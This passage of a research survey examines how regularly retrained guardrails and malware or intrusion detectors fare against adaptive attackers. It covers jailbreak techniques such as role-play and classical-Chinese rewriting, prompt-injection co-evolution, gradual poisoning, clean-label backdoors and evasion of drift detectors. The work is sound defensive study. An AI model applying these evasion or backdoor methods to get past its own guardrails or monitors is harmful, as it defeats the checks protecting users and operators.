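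In these tests, the attack success rate was the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from the guardrail and language model combined. It fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the guardrail had not been trained on. For example, the guardrail might have been trained on a request hidden in one code and then tested on a request hidden in another.

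Much of this improvement came from the generated prompts. Across both kinds of test, the updated guardrail let through 12% of attacks when trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% when trained on the full set of generated ones. An operator who only adds caught attacks to the training data may therefore get much less protection. Generating variants makes the method more like adversarial training, but the second language model imitated the observed attacks and did not search for the guardrail's weaknesses during training.

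Peng and colleagues designed the unseen variants to represent attackers who adapt, but apparently generated them without using the updated guardrail. They assume that later analysis can identify successful jailbreaks, so their results also don't account for the selection problem. In practice, the first correctly labelled example might take weeks to arrive.

Sangfor's guardrail provides some evidence from a deployed system. From April to June 2026, Ming and colleagues used an automated process to update it for new threats. Staff learned of these threats from customers, internal tests, published research and clusters of unusual traffic, and confirmed at least 30 examples of each. Language models then generated about 4,000 harmful and benign samples, and the system retrained the guardrail on the earlier data and a selection of these samples.

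Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examined in detail were jailbreak techniques. They tested the update for each technique on customer traffic kept out of training and on a reproduction of a published attack that used the same technique. The scores are F1, in percent, for the versions just before and just after each update.

| Technique | Customer traffic, before | Customer traffic, after | Published attack, before | Published attack, after |
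|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

The gains were smaller on published attacks than on customer traffic but still substantial, so the guardrail learned more than the exact wording of the training examples. However, the test is not fully independent, because Sangfor's staff also collect techniques from research papers.

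F1 also doesn't show that the role-play update mainly reduced false positives. The original guardrail already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it flagged 66.9% of benign ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of benign ones. This was a large improvement for customers, but it hardly reduced evasion.

The automated process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand, and closed 14 of 15 threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language for which the generating models had little training data, so their samples were poor. These times begin when staff confirm a threat and prepare the examples, so they exclude the days or weeks in which an attack might work unnoticed. The process raises an alert only for clusters of unusual traffic with at least 30 members, so a rare evasion can fail to trigger one.

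*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes a method that learns from a few examples of each new attack as it arrives. Its performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, which might mean that learning from enough different attacks prepares a model for later ones. An operator would then need fewer new examples, but the first attack of an unfamiliar type could still get through. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid updates better suited to misuse where each success does little harm than to misuse where one success could be very damaging.

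## Attackers who adapt after each update

Once an updated filter or detector is in use, attackers can start looking for ways around it. How much protection an update gives therefore depends partly on how long they take to find one.

### A simple timing model

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. An operator updates a detector every T days, and an attacker needs A days after each update to build an attack on the new version. An attack built for the current version succeeds with probability p. Until that attack is ready, the attacker uses the outdated one, which succeeds with probability sp, where s is a fraction.

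If A is less than T, the attacker relies on the outdated attack for A days of each cycle and has a current one for the other T − A days. The average success is

p · [(T − A)/T + s · A/T]

If A is equal to T or longer, the next update arrives before the new attack is ready, and the average is about ps. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the results are:

| Time between updates (T) | Time to rebuild the attack (A) | Average success |
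|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days | 0.69 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 0.18 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 0.87 |

Moving from weekly to daily updates is very effective against an attacker who needs two days to adapt to each one. If the attacker automates this and needs only an hour, almost all of the benefit disappears. To reduce the attacker's average success rate to 0.3, the operator would have to update every 2.4 days against the slow attacker and every 72 minutes against the fast one.

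The middle row matches elShehaby and Matrawy's assumption that an attacker needs at least a day or two. In their test of a neural network under PGD, s was about 0.21 after one update, but s can be much higher. With s = 0.8 and daily updates, the two-day attacker's average success would be 0.72.

The average also applies only to an attacker who strikes at a steady rate. A spammer who sends mail every day may do so, but an intruder who needs to get in only once can wait until the current attack is ready and then succeed with probability 0.9. With weekly updates, this intruder would have five days a week in which to strike.

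The model also keeps p fixed. An update that widens the detector's margins could lower p, which would help against attackers no matter how quickly they adapt.

### What determines the rebuilding time

Attackers learn fastest when the detector gives detailed responses to their queries. In *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues (2026) tested attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The attacker saw the detector's exact score immediately after each change to a network flow and could make up to ten changes per attempt. The fastest attacker took 92 seconds to learn to evade XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting method, and 38 minutes to learn to evade a deep neural network. The slowest combination of attacker and detector took more than 11 hours.

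Real attackers would usually need longer. Ioannou and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favours the attacker, who gets exact scores, instant answers, a generous query limit and complete freedom to change features. When they allowed only three or five queries per attempt, the attacks still worked but were less efficient.

The feedback an attacker gets depends on the system. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider and send test messages to it, and a malware author can buy an antivirus product and test files on a private computer. Someone attacking a company's intrusion detector may learn only that a connection stopped working, which could have other causes. Failed attempts can also alert the security staff and give them labelled examples for the next update.

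An attacker who can't query the target needs data to train a new surrogate. Retraining on fresh data makes such data harder to get if the new data are private, such as a company's internal traffic. It makes little difference if attacker and defender collect their samples from the same public malware feed.

An attacker who doesn't rebuild on a fixed schedule also has to notice the update. Software vendors often announce new versions, but a company that retrains its own detector has no reason to. If the attacker can see whether each attempt succeeds, a few failures strongly suggest an update. With the numbers above, two failures in a row have a probability of 1% while the attack is current and 67% once it is outdated.

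It is uncertain how quickly attackers rebuild in practice. *Whetstones* (2026), which studies malware and detectors that adapt to each other, notes that earlier work tested self-adapting malware in simulators against a single unchanging detector. According to the paper, nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding at scale outside the laboratory, and people still run the most sophisticated intrusions. If so, rebuilding within a few minutes is not yet typical, but operators can't count on it staying rare.

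### Four attackers in a row

In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) exposed a detector to a series of attackers, each trained to use different changes from the others. They reasoned that one update may stop two attackers who use similar tricks, but different tricks force the defender to divide limited analyst time between them.

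The detector was an XGBoost classifier for packets from CICIDS-2017, the benchmark called CICIDS17 earlier. Reinforcement learning rewarded each attacker for evading it, with a penalty for large changes and this bonus for being different:

cos(Cₙ, Pₙ) − average over the other attackers j of cos(Cₙ, Cⱼ)

Pₙ is the attacker's latest change to a packet, Cₙ is the sum of its changes so far, and Cⱼ is the same sum for another attacker. The bonus is largest when an attacker keeps to its own direction and avoids the other attackers' directions.

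After each attack, a second learning program chose how to update the detector. Its options ranged from asking analysts to label uncertain packets to trusting the detector's own labels. This simulates retraining on caught attacks, because the altered packets were available for training. The next attacker then learned to evade the updated detector, so each attack was current. With changes limited to 0.25 per feature, the accuracies were:

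| Attacker | Before the attack | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.98% | 88.96% | 98.48% |
| Second | 96.16% | 34.82% | 92.18% |
| Third | 99.54% | 7.38% | 88.03% |
| Fourth | 94.46% | 4.30% | 92.38% |

Retraining restored accuracy each time, but the next attacker defeated the updated detector. Accuracy under attack fell as low as 4%, which suggests that nearly all the packets in that test were altered malicious ones. If so, accuracy under attack is roughly the share of malicious packets that the detector still caught.

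The later attackers, which faced retrained versions of the detector, did far more damage than the first, which faced the original. Rivas and Piplai report no control in which all four attackers faced the original detector. The later attackers might have defeated it just as easily, so the experiment can't show whether retraining helped, harmed or made no difference.

Rivas and Piplai conclude that the defender adapts mainly to changes it has already seen and stays vulnerable to new strategies. In another of their experiments, one attacker struck three times, with retraining in between, and accuracy fell to 88.80%, 31.50% and 4.76%. The first three attackers in the main experiment produced almost the same sequence, which suggests that the attackers' variety may not be the main reason for the damage. It seems to depend more on the round, perhaps because the retraining or the data in later rounds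 made evasion easier.

The limit on the changes also had surprisingly little effect in some rounds. The third attacker left accuracy at about 7.4% whether the limit was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.25. The first left it between 88% and 91% at every limit, including 0.001. This may be because decision trees can react sharply to tiny changes if many packets have values next to a split. Another possible explanation is that the attacked packets were already harder to classify. The paper does not make clear whether the accuracies before and during an attack come from the same packets.

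The attacks took place entirely in feature space, where each packet was a row of 1,825 numbers. If these numbers are bytes scaled from 0 to 1, as in the group's previous study, the smallest real change to a byte is 1/255, or about 0.004. At a limit of 0.001, the attacker would need several steps in the same direction to change a byte by that much. Yet the fourth attacker reduced accuracy from 70.59% to 7.84% at this limit, so at least some of the evasions may have been impossible in real traffic.

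### The same group's earlier study

In the 2025 study, Rivas and colleagues gave the attacker a list of packet changes meant to keep the attack working. For example, it could alter the time-to-live value, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, or the window size, which tells the other machine how much data to send. The attacker and defender took turns over 120 batches of data, and the attacker had access to each updated detector on its next turn.

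The researchers used CICIDS-2017 and ACI-IoT, a 2023 recording of a network of household devices. They trained attackers with the reinforcement-learning methods SAC, DDPG and PPO. Each cell gives accuracy before and during the attack. The ACI-IoT figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Data and attacker | Before the defender adapted | After the defender adapted |
|---|---|---|
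| CICIDS-2017, SAC | 97.08% → 64.46% | 91.89% → 78.48% |
| CICIDS-2017, DDPG | 97.50% → 64.33% | 93.72% → 77.57% |
| CICIDS-2017, PPO | 96.25% → 69.44% | 96.12% → 75.88% |
| ACI-IoT, SAC | 97.62% → 68.46% | 86.07% → 68.01% |
| ACI-IoT, DDPG | 94.59% → 69.65% | 79.62% → 66.21% |
| ACI-IoT, PPO | 93.46% → 69.50% | 85.92% → 68.35% |

On CICIDS-2017, accuracy under attack rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the defender adapted. This is some evidence that retraining on attacks can help against current ones, provided the attackers had trained again on the updated detector, as the description of the turns implies. On ACI-IoT, accuracy under attack fell slightly for all three attackers after the update. The attacks caused a smaller drop than before, but only because accuracy before the attacks was already 7 to 15 points lower.

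Rivas and Piplai state that their varied attackers reduced accuracy to an average of 35%, compared with about 68% in the earlier work. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The earlier CICIDS-2017 data were balanced. If half the tested packets were benign, accuracy would have stayed near 50% even with every malicious packet evading detection. Under that assumption, and with 97% of the benign packets still classified correctly, the 64.46% accuracy in the top row means the detector caught only about 32% of the malicious ones. Much of the apparent difference between the studies could therefore come from the mix of packets in the tests.

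### Training the attacker and detector together

Ioannou and colleagues used their attackers to improve the detector as well as to test it. They retrained it on data that included successful evasions and added benign examples, and accepted the new version only if its F1 score improved and its false alarms stayed within bounds. Because the defender controls the attacker, this method is closer to adversarial training than to retraining on fresh data.

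The flows came from DReLAB, a collection of benign traffic and altered botnet traffic with 39 features. Every attacker reduced the F1 score of the three main detectors to zero. The generous limit on changes may be one reason. An attempt could have ten steps, each moving a feature by up to 10% of its range, so the procedure as written let an attacker move a feature across its entire range. But the score also fell sharply when the researchers allowed changes to only 12 features that a real attacker could plausibly influence, such as packet timing and size.

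After retraining, several detectors had an F1 score of 1.0000 or close to it. Ioannou and colleagues describe this as recovery, but they measured it on an untouched test set, not on new attacks. The original detectors had scored just as well on that set before the researchers attacked them. The high final scores therefore show that retraining did not harm ordinary performance, but they provide little evidence about robustness.

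A second cycle is more informative. The researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against a retrained neural network:

| Measure | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| F1 under the new attack | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Training episodes the attacker needed | 500 | 1,200 |
| Total time for attack and retraining | 1,345 seconds | 1,587 seconds |

The attacker needed 2.4 times as many episodes and still did less damage, so retraining on attacks appears to have improved robustness. But an F1 of 0.31 is very low. If false alarms were as rare as in the first cycle, the detector caught only about 18% of the attacked flows.

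In the timing model, this is a modest reduction in p. The attacker took longer to train, but the whole cycle still took less than half an hour, so daily updates would hardly affect an attacker this fast. The result comes from one combination of attacker and detector. Ioannou and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last over more cycles or against an attacker that keeps what it has learned instead of starting again.

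These studies of intrusion detectors all include attacks in the training data, so they don't test whether retraining on fresh data alone helps against an attacker who adapts. Their results give little reason to expect that it would. If a detector remains vulnerable after training on an attacker's previous changes, leaving those examples out is unlikely to help.

*CoDeL* (2026) includes the kind of controls that these experiments lack. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language-model agent reads. The researchers let both sides adapt, then repeated the experiment with one side frozen:

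| Side that adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.294 | 0.032 |
| Defender only | 0.404 | 0.000 |
| Attacker only | 0.273 | 0.662 |

The attacker could learn, since its success more than doubled against an unchanged defender (bottom row). The defender's training therefore made a large difference when both sides adapted.

The middle row has the best final score but is the weakest evidence of robustness, because the attacks came from a fixed set. The defender was blocking almost all of them after three rounds and learned little more from the remaining rounds. An operator who keeps testing new versions on a stored collection of old attacks could also see none succeed, and that result would be similarly weak evidence of robustness.

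### Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

Even when both sides adapt, a falling attack success rate does not prove that the defender has become robust. The attacker may instead be stuck on strategies that no longer work. The usual remedy is adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence with attacks designed specifically against it.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) gives an example from research on detecting online influence campaigns. The researchers froze four finished detectors and trained new attackers against each for 100 iterations. The attackers began from three different starting points and used random seeds that had not been used to train the detectors.

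In each detector's worst case, the new attackers evaded the fully co-evolved detector 23% of the time and the detector with ordinary static training 81% of the time. A detector that had co-evolved with only one type of attacker missed 64% of attacks in its worst case, but only 31% when the new attackers started out like its training opponents. Testing only from that starting point would have produced a miss rate less than half its worst-case rate.

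An adaptive test of a regularly retrained detector needs a new attack for every version. It should also give the attacker knowledge of how the operator retrains and when updates arrive, since a real attacker may be able to work this out. elShehaby and Matrawy reused attacks, so their test doesn't meet this standard.

An adaptive test still gives only a lower bound on how often attackers could evade a detector. An attacker who trains for more than 100 iterations, or uses a better method, might evade the co-evolved detector more than 23% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report the attacker's budget with the result. For a retrained detector, they should also compare the time taken to build the attack with the time between updates.

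### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Attackers respond to the detector, and the operator then retrains on the data they produce. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop, in which a model influences the data it later has to handle. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Repeated risk minimisation, their name for repeated retraining, follows the rule

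θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it produces the same model. The operator then gains nothing from further retraining unless something else changes.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss and the data both behave well enough. Three numbers matter:

- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. It has to be above zero, which makes the loss strongly convex.
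- β limits how quickly the loss gradient can change as the parameters or the data change.
- κ, usually written ε, limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters.

The condition is κ < γ/β. For example, with γ = 1 and β = 2, a change of one unit in the model must move the data by less than half a unit. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. Even when they all hold, the model reaches the exact stable point only after infinitely many updates, so in practice operators stop when the changes become small.

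Evasion can easily violate these assumptions. A small change to a filter may make spammers abandon one disguise for a completely different one, which makes κ very large. Neural networks also generally lack a strongly convex loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits security better because attackers care about what a detector catches, not its weights, although they can still react abruptly.

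Without the condition, retraining may cycle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 gets the outcome 0, so retraining moves it to 0, which produces the outcome 1. *Performative Prediction* gives a toy example that produces the same alternating sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0, although the best choice is to stay at ½. A spam filter trained only on last week's mail could cycle in a similar way if spammers alternated between two disguises. Keeping examples of both disguises in the training data would be an obvious way to break the cycle.

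Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible model once the model's effect on the data is counted. This can happen even when κ is below γ/β, which ensures that retraining converges to that point.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is θ²/2 − mθ, where m is the average of the data. Suppose also that the data respond to the model so that m = 0.75θ. Here γ and β are both 1 and κ is 0.75, so the condition holds.

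The operator starts at θ = 1, which makes m = 0.75 and the loss −0.25 (lower is better). The best choice on these data is θ = 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed the same. But the data change in response to the update, m falls to about 0.56, and the loss rises to −0.14, worse than before the update. The next update moves θ to 0.56, and the loss rises again once the data change. Although each update is the best choice for the existing data, repeated retraining moves θ steadily towards 0, where the loss is 0, the highest value it can have after the data change in response.

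The theory also assumes that the operator sees correctly labeled data on how attackers respond to each update, which is often untrue of successful evasions. But a stable point can be unsafe even with perfect labels. Suppose a filter reads only text, and every spammer starts sending the message as a picture with no text. The filter can't distinguish this spam from legitimate picture-only mail, so if most picture-only mail is legitimate, it lets all of it through. Retraining on more of the same mail produces the same filter, and the spammers have no reason to change.

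## How updates can make evasion easier

Some updates fail to help, as when a filter never learns to catch picture-only spam, but others make a detector easier to evade than before. This happens either because an attacker has influenced the new data or because training has changed the model in ways the operator did not check.

### Gradual poisoning

Anyone who sends traffic through a network or uploads files to a public malware feed may contribute to the next training set, so each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the model.

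Suppose an intrusion detector learns only from normal traffic. It measures one feature, which averages 10, and raises an alert when a flow is more than 2 above the average, so the threshold starts at 12. The attacker wants to send flows at 15. Each week, the operator retrains the detector on the past week's flows, leaving out any that raised an alert. The attacker sends harmless flows exactly at the threshold, which raise no alert but pull up the average and, with it, the threshold.

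| Attacker's share of the training data | Threshold after 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates | Limit after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.20 | 12.22 | 12.22 | 12.22 |
| 50% | 13.00 | 13.50 | 13.75 | 14.00 |
| 75% | 13.50 | 14.63 | 15.47 | 18.00 |

An attacker who supplies 75% of the data can send the intended flows after three updates, but one who supplies 50% or less never can, because each week's genuine traffic pulls the average back. If f is the attacker's share, the threshold approaches 12 + 2f/(1 − f), so the attacker needs more than 60% of the data to reach 15. Few attackers could supply that much of a company's traffic. But if the detector keeps a separate profile for each machine, someone who controls one machine could supply nearly all the data for that machine's profile.

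*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* analyses detectors that compare inputs with an average. Its bounds show that an unconstrained attacker can poison such a detector effectively, but that suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

Real detectors can be much more sensitive to poisoning than the invented one. Early tests used a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which learns the main patterns of traffic across a network's links. When trained on clean data, it missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the attacker's route doubled that share, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. A slower attack, in which traffic volume grew by 5% from week to week, had a 50% chance of success over three weeks. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated poisoning against this type of detector and developed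 a defence.

Classifiers trained on both benign and malicious examples face a similar attack. *BEBP* (2018) describes "chronic poisoning" of intrusion detectors. The attacker repeatedly adds samples that the current model labels normal but that lie close to its decision boundary. Each update moves the boundary further towards the malicious data, and detection becomes significantly worse after several rounds.

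Leaving out data that raised an alert slows such attacks but doesn't prevent them. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes this precaution and still finds that an attacker can train a detector to accept particular false readings, such as a wrong water level. The attacker has to make the changes gradually and, if the retraining schedule is secret, inject them several times. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), however, tests an industrial control detector that mixes old training data with new, and considers industrial control detectors more robust to poisoning than models in other fields.

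Evasive files that enter the training data labelled benign also poison it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models an operator who uses an independent classifier to label evasive malware for training. The update amounts to adversarial training if that classifier labels every file malicious, and to the worst possible poisoning if it labels every file benign.

### Backdoors in correctly labelled files

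Retraining can make evasion easier even when the new data is labeled correctly. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to harmless files and uploads them. Analysts correctly label the files benign, and the retrained classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a benign file. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware to evade detection. Retraining normally makes an attack outdated, but here it can create the weakness that the attacker planned to use.

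*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies external and crowdsourced threat feeds as a particular risk. According to *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), correctly labelled poisoned samples may also gradually shift the decision boundary until other malware gets through. The paper describes protecting systems that choose which new samples experts should label as an open problem.

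*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) measures the effect of such a backdoor on neural malware classifiers, using Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, and AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data, trained a surrogate on it and calculated one change to apply to every malicious file. The researchers first used this change as an ordinary evasion attack on the original classifier. They then added it to benign files, retrained the classifier from scratch with those files included, and repeated the evasion attack with the same change.

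The table gives the share of altered malware that the classifier labelled benign when the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

| Data and limit on the change | Original classifier | Classifier retrained with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 per feature | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, 0.5 per feature | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Bodmas, 1 per feature | 100% | 100% |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
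| AndroZoo, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The attacker added 1,000 poisoned files to the training data for Bodmas and 4,000 for AndroZoo, or about 3% and 5% of the data if the researchers' balancing made the two classes equal in size. The poison helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With the largest changes allowed on Bodmas, the attack succeeded 100% of the time even without poison, so its 100% success rate with 100 poisoned files, about 0.3% of the data, does not show that 100 files are enough to create a backdoor.

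Poisoning sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. When the surrogate was a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, the success rate on Bodmas fell at every limit, for example from 92.5% to 84.7% at 0.5. The researchers report no control model retrained on ordinary new files, so retraining itself may account for part of any rise or fall in the success rate.

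Operators can make backdoors harder to plant by limiting how much training data any one contributor can add, although an attacker may be able to get around the limit by opening many accounts. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to mitigate clean-label backdoors in intrusion detectors.

### Malware that only the new version misses

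An update can let malware through even if nobody has tampered with the data. In a negative flip, the new version misses a malicious file that the old one caught, so an attacker can simply keep old files and retry them unchanged after each update. If 100 files each have a 4% chance of flipping and the flips are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 98%. Variants of one program would probably tend to flip together, which would lower that chance.

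*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measures these flips on two collections of apps, ELSA (2017–2019) and TESSERACT (2014–2018). The researchers updated each detector with three months of apps at a time. After every update, they tested it on separate apps from that period and all earlier ones. These are the averages for a small neural network, with flips as a share of all malware tested:

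| Update method | ELSA, malware caught | ELSA, negative flips | TESSERACT, malware caught | TESSERACT, negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new apps | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
| Fine-tuning on all apps so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |
| Fine-tuning with PCT | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |

The researchers say the problem affects up to 3–6% of previously detected malware. The true share is slightly higher because their formula divides by all malware, including files the old version had already missed. On ELSA, 3.17% of all malware is about 3.8% of the malware the detector caught before the update. Some other models had higher flip rates, such as 6.44% for one linear SVM and 7.08% for a CNN.

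The remedy in the bottom row, positive congruent training (PCT), penalises the new model f for giving different outputs from the old one. For each training app x, it adds this term to the loss:

λ · [α + β · 1(old model was right)] · ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

The penalty is heavier for apps the old model classified correctly, because the indicator 1(…) equals 1 for those apps and 0 for the rest. The parameters λ, α and β set the penalty's strength. PCT reduced flips by about two thirds on ELSA and 40% on TESSERACT. For the CNN, it reduced flips from 7.08% to 3.35%.

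A model that changes less also learns less from the new data. On TESSERACT, PCT lowered the share of malware caught by 3.6 percentage points, considerably more than it reduced flips. The drop was larger on apps from the current and later periods, where detection fell from 70.8% to 61.9%. At the same time, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) rose from 84.1% to 89.6%, so lowering the alert threshold might recover some of the lost detections. Comparing the methods at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the loss remains.

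Operators can also use signatures to block known files, and these signatures stay the same when the model changes. But the researchers point out that slightly modified malware can evade a signature, and old Android families keep producing new variants.

### Inputs that become vulnerable

Updates can also make a model less robust on some inputs. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a robustness negative flip as an input on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They rebuild the attack for each model, so a flip means that the new model has a weakness the old one did not appear to have.

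The researchers compared seven image classifiers on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR10, using a variant of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. All seven had already undergone training meant to make them robust. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of the photographs became vulnerable. In one such update, the error rate under attack fell only slightly, from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 6.3% of the photographs became vulnerable while about 7.2% became safe. In four updates on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, 2.1% to 2.9% became vulnerable.

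An attacker who can choose among many inputs could benefit from such an update even though average robustness has improved. A malware author, for example, needs only one program that the new detector misses.

Angioni and colleagues tried to limit these flips with robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). It starts from the new model and repeats two steps. The first generates an attack x′ on each training image with a randomised form of FGSM. The second adjusts the model to reduce

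γ · L(f, x′, y) + α · D(f, f_new) + β · 1(old model resists x′) · D(f, f_old)

Here f is the model in training, f_new is the new model before fine-tuning, and D measures how much two models' outputs on x′ differ. The first term rewards correct answers under attack. The second keeps f close to f_new, and the third keeps f close to the old model wherever the old model resisted the attack. The weights γ, α and β sum to 1. Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model trained under such a constraint can still improve with more data at the usual rate.

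RCAT reduced robustness flips only slightly compared with simply installing the new model, by an average of 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 0.66 on ImageNet. The estimated uncertainty in a single flip rate was about 0.5 points, so the CIFAR10 gain is too small to be strong evidence that RCAT helps. In the update that made 6.3% of photographs newly vulnerable, RCAT lowered that share only to 6.0%. Over four successive ImageNet updates, RCAT's flip rate stayed at about 2%.

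PCT, the remedy for ordinary flips, made robustness much worse. In one CIFAR10 update, it reduced ordinary errors from 12.89% to 5.35%, but errors under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. In that update, a robust model was fine-tuned with PCT on unaltered photographs, without generating attacks. The researchers did not test the same fine-tuning without the PCT penalty, so the penalty may not be responsible for all the damage. An operator who fine-tunes an adversarially trained detector on ordinary fresh data should therefore check whether it still resists attacks.

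None of these tests used fresh data. Angioni and colleagues replaced one finished image model with another, often with a different architecture. A routine update changes a model less, which might cause fewer flips, but the data may also change, which could cause more. Angioni and colleagues suggest studying malware and spam detection in future work.

### Old attacks that return

An update can cause negative flips without causing forgetting, which is an overall decline in performance on older data. If an updated detector misses 10 old malicious files that it previously caught but catches 10 others that it previously missed, there are 10 negative flips but no net forgetting.

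For example, suppose a detector trains only on the last three months of data. Analysts catch a new disguise in January, and the next version learns to recognise it. Attackers stop using it, so by May no examples are left in the training window. A later version may no longer recognise the disguise, so attackers can use it again. Fine-tuning can have the same effect.

Training on all earlier data gave the best protection in the Android tests. On TESSERACT, a detector trained this way caught 92.3% of past and current malware, compared with 84.9% for one fine-tuned on new apps alone. On current and later apps, the figures were 71.1% and 70.8%, so keeping old data mainly helped the detector recognise malware it had already seen. In the KronoDroid study, training on a longer history even lowered accuracy for detectors that used system calls.

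Keeping every sample also takes a lot of storage. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products, records around 450,000 new malware samples a day. Replay needs much less storage, but with only 200 saved apps it barely improved detection on TESSERACT and slightly lowered it on ELSA. Larger stores, of up to 1,000 apps, reduced flips by nearly half in tests that combined replay with PCT. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed windows of recent data with methods that select a small but varied training set. It found that selecting samples and retraining only after detecting drift could maintain performance efficiently.

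Forgetting was much worse when the Android model had to identify malware families and each update added ten new ones. It reached 62 percentage points with one method designed to prevent it. Identifying families is harder than separating malicious apps from benign ones, so this figure probably overstates forgetting in an ordinary detector.

These tests used unaltered apps. The model might more easily lose the ability to detect an evasion that analysts rarely caught than a common malware family, especially if a small replay store contains no examples of that evasion. Saving confirmed evasions separately would prevent that loss.

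### Fooling the drift detector

Attackers can also target the drift detector that triggers retraining or selects files for analysts to label. If the detector does not flag an evasive file as unusual, analysts may never see the file.

Besides their poisoning tests, Yang and colleagues studied attacks that had to fool both a malware classifier and a drift detector. Each month, analysts examined the 500 files that looked most unlike the training data, about 8% of the new Windows files and 12% of the new Android apps. The researchers assumed that analysts would recognise any malware they examined, so an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the file benign and the file's drift score kept it out of the top 500.

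The experiment covered two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder to turn each file into a short list of numbers, then measures how far the file is from the centre of each class. Transcendent compares a file's distance from a decision boundary with the distances of training files in the same class. These methods can give different results. Suppose, in one dimension, that benign files cluster around 0, malware is near 10 and the boundary is at 5. An attacker who moves a malicious file from 10 to 1 makes it typical by both measures. If the attacker moves it to −12, it is still typical by Transcendent's measure because it is far from the boundary on the benign side, but CADE may flag it because it is far from both class centres.

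Larger changes generally made the classifier easier to fool, but beyond a certain size they could make the combined attack on the classifier and CADE less successful, because they created such unusual feature values that CADE flagged the files for inspection. Large changes calculated from a surrogate classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. On the Windows data, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the malware classifier's internal values instead of the autoencoder's.

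Adding more poisoned files to the training data could also reduce the combined success rate. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder must distinguish many poisoned files to reconstruct them, and that there isn't enough space for them all near the benign centre. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files grew from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so the effect depends on the model.

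An attacker who knew about the drift detector could probably do better. Yang and colleagues calculated each change from either a surrogate classifier or a surrogate autoencoder, but not both. An attacker could target both at once, or stop before the change became large enough to look strange. However, the researchers changed feature values without building working programs. They limited the Windows attacks to the 17 of 2,381 features they considered feasible to change, but allowed the Android attacks to add any feature.

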